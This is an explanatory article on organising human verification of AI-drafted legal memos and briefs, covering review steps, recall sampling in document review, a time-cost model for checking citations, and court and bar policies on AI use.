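A reviewer could find the signature date and the confidentiality clause by reading the contract before the memo. The later decision is harder to find because it isn't in the file. Schwarcz describes senior lawyers who look at a junior's draft and say there might be a case on the point, or ask whether the writer considered a particular counterargument. He expects that habit to help them with AI drafts too, but he hasn't tested it.

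## How should review be organised, and when is it worth the cost?

A reviewer who checks the citations in the designer's memo will find nothing wrong with them. Finding the later decision and the date of her signature requires separate checks, and a lawyer who tries to do everything at once before a deadline may only get through the citations. A firm can avoid this by splitting the review into steps and assigning each one to a named person.

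### From intake to signature

| Step | Failure it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The signatory sorts the task by consequence and decides whether to use AI | A quick glance at work on which a client will stake a product or a lawsuit | Professional judgment |
| 2. Software looks up citations, matches quotations and runs a citator | Invented cases and altered quotations | Tests with seeded errors |
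| 3. A named person opens every authority the draft relies on | Real sources that don't support the statement; colleagues who each assume that another has checked | Court cases; one trial of linked evidence |
| 4. A second person tests the argument and looks for what is missing | An omitted authority; an answer to the wrong question | Professional judgment |
| 5. Someone rechecks the draft after every later edit | Errors that creep in during polishing | Court cases |
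| 6. The signatory reads the final version and the record of checks, then signs | A signature on a version nobody checked | Rules on signatures |

The stakes of a task depend on who will act on the work, whether they can undo their actions, and whether anyone else will check the work. A freedom-to-operate opinion may need more internal review than a routine motion because no opponent will read the opinion.

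*From Process to Evidence* lists five options for a lawyer when checking would cost too much: turn down the task, do it without the AI tool, use the tool only for parts that are easy to check, check everything anyway, or check some of it and accept the remaining risk. A lawyer who checks only part of a filing still certifies all of it.

New Jersey's public defender office chose not to use generated answers. Experienced defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, and 66% of the answers had problems. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* explains that the office instead got a search tool for its own 2,896 appeal briefs. A model only writes short summaries to help defenders decide which briefs to open. This avoids invented arguments, but the search can still miss relevant passages. On a public test set built from the defenders' queries,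 the best off-the-shelf search model placed only 37% of the relevant passages among its first five results.

In step 4, the second person should get the question and the client's file before the draft, so that they don't miss something like the signature date in the designer's contract. A lawyer who works alone, like many of those in the sanctions cases, can at least return to the file the next day with the draft closed.

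The recheck in step 5 should cover sentences as well as citations. If an editor shortens "probably not work product" to "not work product", the citation stays the same but may no longer support the sentence.

### Sampling thousands of documents

Checking every authority takes time, and litigation offers a precedent for checking only a sample. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents covered by the other side's requests, called responsive documents, and a large company may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails to find them. In technology-assisted review, software learns from documents that lawyers have labeled and predicts which of the others are responsive, so nobody has to read them all. US courts have accepted this for over a decade because the parties can measure how well it worked.

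The usual measure is recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review found. Nobody knows the total number of responsive documents, so the parties estimate it from samples, including samples of the documents the review rejected. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered a procedure with three random samples. A lawyer familiar with the case relabels all the sampled documents without knowing their earlier labels or which sample each came from. For an invented collection of 100,000 documents, the result might look like this.

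| Pile | Documents | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimate for whole pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 10,000 | 500 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Rejected by a person | 20,000 | 500 | 10 | 400 |
| Excluded by software | 70,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 2,100 |

estimated recall = 9,000 / (9,000 + 400 + 2,100) ≈ 78%

Gilbert's order treats a recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the parties also have to consider whether the missed documents are new and important. One missed email in which competitors agree on a price could matter far more than 2,500 missed copies of a newsletter. The order requires a similar test when people review everything without software. *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, contains a nearly identical procedure.

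An elusion test samples only the documents nobody reviewed, to estimate elusion, the share of them that are relevant. In the example, elusion is 60 in 2,000, or 3%. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that a sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, and that this led to an "odd fixation" on that sample size.

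A review can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 documents are relevant, and the review finds 100 of them and discards everything else. The discarded pile then has 900 relevant documents among 99,900, so elusion is 0.9%, but recall is 10%.

Recall estimates are also less precise than the sample size suggests. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that even samples of 385 or 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate, which may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. A sample of 385 estimates a proportion of the whole collection to within about five percentage points. But only responsive documents count toward recall, and in the example above, a random sample of 385 from the whole collection would include about 44 of them, so the margin of error on recall would be about 12 points. Webber (2012), in *Approximate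 Recall Confidence Intervals*, recommends giving a range instead of a single figure, and notes that ranges calculated by one method miss the true value too often.

The sample also has to be random. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) describes software that sorted 56,198 web pages of German health insurers and gave 37,983 of them low priority. A model rechecked 300 low-priority pages and raised concerns about 100. Möller had deliberately included riskier pages in this sample, so the one-third rate can't be applied to the other low-priority pages. Nobody had confirmed that the concerns were justified, either.

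### Thirty authorities in one brief

Suppose a brief cites 30 authorities, one of which doesn't exist. A lawyer who checks ten at random will miss it two times out of three. A 95% chance of catching it requires checking 29, so the lawyer might as well check them all.

Document review is judged by the share of responsive documents found, so missing a fifth of them can be acceptable, whereas a single invented case in a brief can lead to a sanction. *From Process to Evidence* also points out that document review starts with a fixed collection, while a brief has no set of discarded documents to check for authorities it should have cited. Both court orders on sampling assume that the collection is complete, so an email on a phone nobody searched doesn't count as missed.

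A patent search falls in between. The search for the vacuum cup returned 212 documents, and the analyst read 60 abstracts, leaving 152 unread. An attorney could read a random 50 of those as an elusion test. But if one of the 152 anticipates the claim, the sample will miss it about two times out of three. Since one document can defeat a claim, the attorney should read all 152 abstracts. This still won't turn up the baby bottle leaflet, because the search didn't cover it.

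A firm that produces hundreds of memos can run the same spot checks on finished memos as on audit logs. If 300 randomly chosen citations contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, though any particular memo could still contain a bad citation. *From Process to Evidence* concludes that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document, which is right for a single brief but goes too far for a large set of memos.

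### Does checking cancel the time saved?

If a lawyer has to open every authority, using AI may not save much time. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any gain in efficiency is matched by a greater need to check the output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. The argument starts from two flaws in AI models: they have no grasp of whether a statement is true, and users can't see how they reached an answer. Because lawyers must stand behind everything they produce, they have to check all of it. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he also argues that automated checkers don't remove this work, because they may have the same flaws.

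Yuvaraj himself calls the verification-value paradox a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), published in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, mainly objects that lawyers have always checked everything, including junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports. On this view, AI changes when the checking happens but doesn't create it. The article also objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes and judges AI largely by general chatbots that no lawyer should use for research.

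A lawyer with over thirty years in practice disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that confirming an invented case doesn't exist can take a long time, a problem that textbooks and citators don't cause, and that reviewers also have to find what the AI left out.

Slaw is right that AI-assisted work should be compared with doing the whole job by hand. A lawyer who researches a memo without AI reads the cases along the way, so reading them after an AI has drafted the memo isn't extra work. But whether review is worthwhile depends on how long each approach takes, and neither Yuvaraj's summary nor Slaw's reply gives timings.

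Suppose a memo takes 6 hours to write by hand. Writing instructions for an AI and getting a draft back takes half an hour, and the draft has 30 citations to check.

net saving = H − D − n·t − Δp·L

H is the time the memo takes without AI, D is the drafting time with AI, n is the number of citations, and t is the time to check each one. Δp is the increase in the probability of a serious missed error when AI is used, and L is the loss from that error, converted into hours. The last column of the table assumes that Δp is 2 percentage points and L is 100 hours.

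| Time per citation | Total checking | Total with AI | Saving before missed errors | Saving after missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1.5 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 minutes | 4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.5 hours | −0.5 hours |
| 11 minutes | 5.5 hours | 6 hours | None | −2 hours |

Yuvaraj's hypothesis thus holds in this example at 8 minutes per citation but not at 3. The lawyer might get down to 3 minutes because the draft shows each quotation in context beside the statement it supports, which saves searching. But if the lawyer gets there by reading less carefully, Δp rises. At 6 percentage points, the expected loss from missed errors is 6 hours, which turns the 4-hour saving into a net loss of 2 hours.

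The commenter's objection also changes the estimated saving. If two of the 30 cases don't exist, and the lawyer spends 45 minutes on each before giving up, the saving at 8 minutes per citation falls from 90 minutes to 16. The table also leaves out the search for missing authorities. A lawyer researching by hand does some of this already, but one who starts from a finished draft has to do it separately. An extra hour of searching would reduce that 90-minute saving to 30 minutes, before accounting for any missed errors.

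L varies far more between tasks than checking time does. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes verification costs as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. For an internal summary that a colleague will reread anyway, L may be an hour. For an opinion that clears a product for launch, it could be many times the fees for the whole matter.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-generated briefs because sanctions and malpractice claims make skipping the check more expensive than doing it. The growing number of court cases over unchecked briefs shows that many lawyers skip it anyway. The threat is also weaker for work that never reaches a court.

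The Los Angeles trial is some evidence against the strongest form of the paradox, because the assistant saved time even with the students' checking included. But work on a fixed list of requirements is easier to speed up than research on an open question.

### Own view, planted errors and bad drafts

A reviewer can form a view before or after reading the AI's draft. Forming it first gives the reviewer something to compare the draft with, but it takes time, and a full second analysis would eliminate any saving. One compromise is to spend ten minutes on the file, then write down the questions that need answers, the likely conclusion and any authority that comes to mind.

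This recommendation rests on professional judgment, because the trials with law students didn't compare the two orders. The Minnesota trial suggests that writing a first draft without AI offers limited protection. Its students wrote their own memos before revising them with AI, and some of the strongest memos still got worse.

Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention. New York's state bar advises legal aid organizations to track the share of AI outputs that staff accept on first review. *From Process to Evidence* notes that a high share could mean either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. A firm can find out which by putting known errors into a few drafts and counting how many the reviewer finds.

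Planted errors should resemble those that software misses. An invented case tests very little if a database lookup would catch it, so it is better to delete a controlling authority or attach a genuine quotation to a point it doesn't support. The firm should plant errors only in copies of finished work, so that none end up in a live filing. A reviewer who finds 8 of 10 planted errors might catch anywhere from about 44% to 97% of errors of that kind. Researchers, including Liu and colleagues, have used seeded errors to test software, but whether to use them to supervise lawyers is a matter of judgment.

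A reviewer also needs a rule for when to discard a draft instead of repairing it. An invented quotation or case should normally be enough to discard it, unless the reviewer can trace the error to an isolated cause. The Louisiana lawyer who drafted a motion with Claude would have avoided his fine by following such a rule. A draft that answers the wrong question should also be discarded, however good its citations are.

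Otherwise, the lawyer can compare the time needed to finish the review with the time needed to start again. Suppose the first ten citations in the 6-hour memo take 8 minutes each to check, and three of them are bad. At the same rate, the other 20 contain six more. Checking those 20 takes 160 minutes, and replacing nine bad authorities at 30 minutes each takes 270, which is more than 7 hours in total. Writing the memo by hand takes 6, so the lawyer should discard the draft, regardless of the time already spent on it. Many lawyers will find this hard to accept at the end of a long day, so it helps to set the rule in advance.

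### Training the people who will review

Junior lawyers used to learn the law partly by doing the research that AI now does. Today's juniors will later have to review AI drafts. Mik (2024) argues in *Caveat Lector* that less competent users detect fewer hallucinations. The models have improved since she wrote, but this problem may have become worse because the remaining errors are less obvious.

Seeing an AI fail seems to make people check its work more. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India, in which those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. The survey relied on students' accounts of their own habits, and it can't establish which came first, because students who check more are also more likely to find fabrications. The paper suggests training students to look for the AI's mistakes as they research.

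A firm could use an exercise to train junior lawyers to review AI drafts. The junior answers a question by hand, then reviews an AI draft on the same question in which a supervisor has added an unsupported citation, removed an authority and left out an issue. The supervisor then records what the junior found and missed for each type of error, because a single total wouldn't reveal that a junior finds every bad citation but never notices an omission. No trial has yet shown that such exercises improve later reviews, and the Minnesota trial found no loss of understanding after one afternoon with AI, so how much unaided practice juniors need is still a matter of judgment.

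Juniors also need permission to object, which the associate in *Lexos* seems to have lacked. A protocol can give whoever checks the authorities the power to stop a filing until someone resolves the problem.

### What courts and firms have put in writing

Part 161, the New York state courts' rules on AI in filings, took effect on 1 June 2026. It includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where the model rule applies, lawyers and self-represented parties must understand the AI tool's capabilities and limitations, review the filing carefully, and independently make sure that it contains no fabricated material. The rule doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

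The New York courts' 2025 interim policy for their own judges and staff treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing, even on a private system. The courts' technology division approves products as technologically safe to use, but its approval does not mean that a product suits a particular legal task. Every employee must take AI training. The courts' advisory committee adds that judges may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment.

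The State Bar of California's November 2025 framework for internal use of AI requires staff to check all AI-generated content against primary materials and then submit it to independent human review, according to Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026). The report draws on 17 interviews, nine of them with judges and judicial officers. Most of the legal experts interviewed saw no need for sweeping new rules. The report also advises courts to adopt professional legal AI platforms, which Thomson Reuters sells.

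In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, decided by a federal court in Mississippi in June 2026, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with hallucinations. *From Process to Evidence* blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and the task required. That may be too generous to the lawyer, since even a brief check would probably have exposed an invented case. But a policy that only tells everyone to verify is easy to ignore. A form listing each authority, with a blank for the name of the person who opened it, would be harder to ignore if the firm refused to file anything until every blank was filled.
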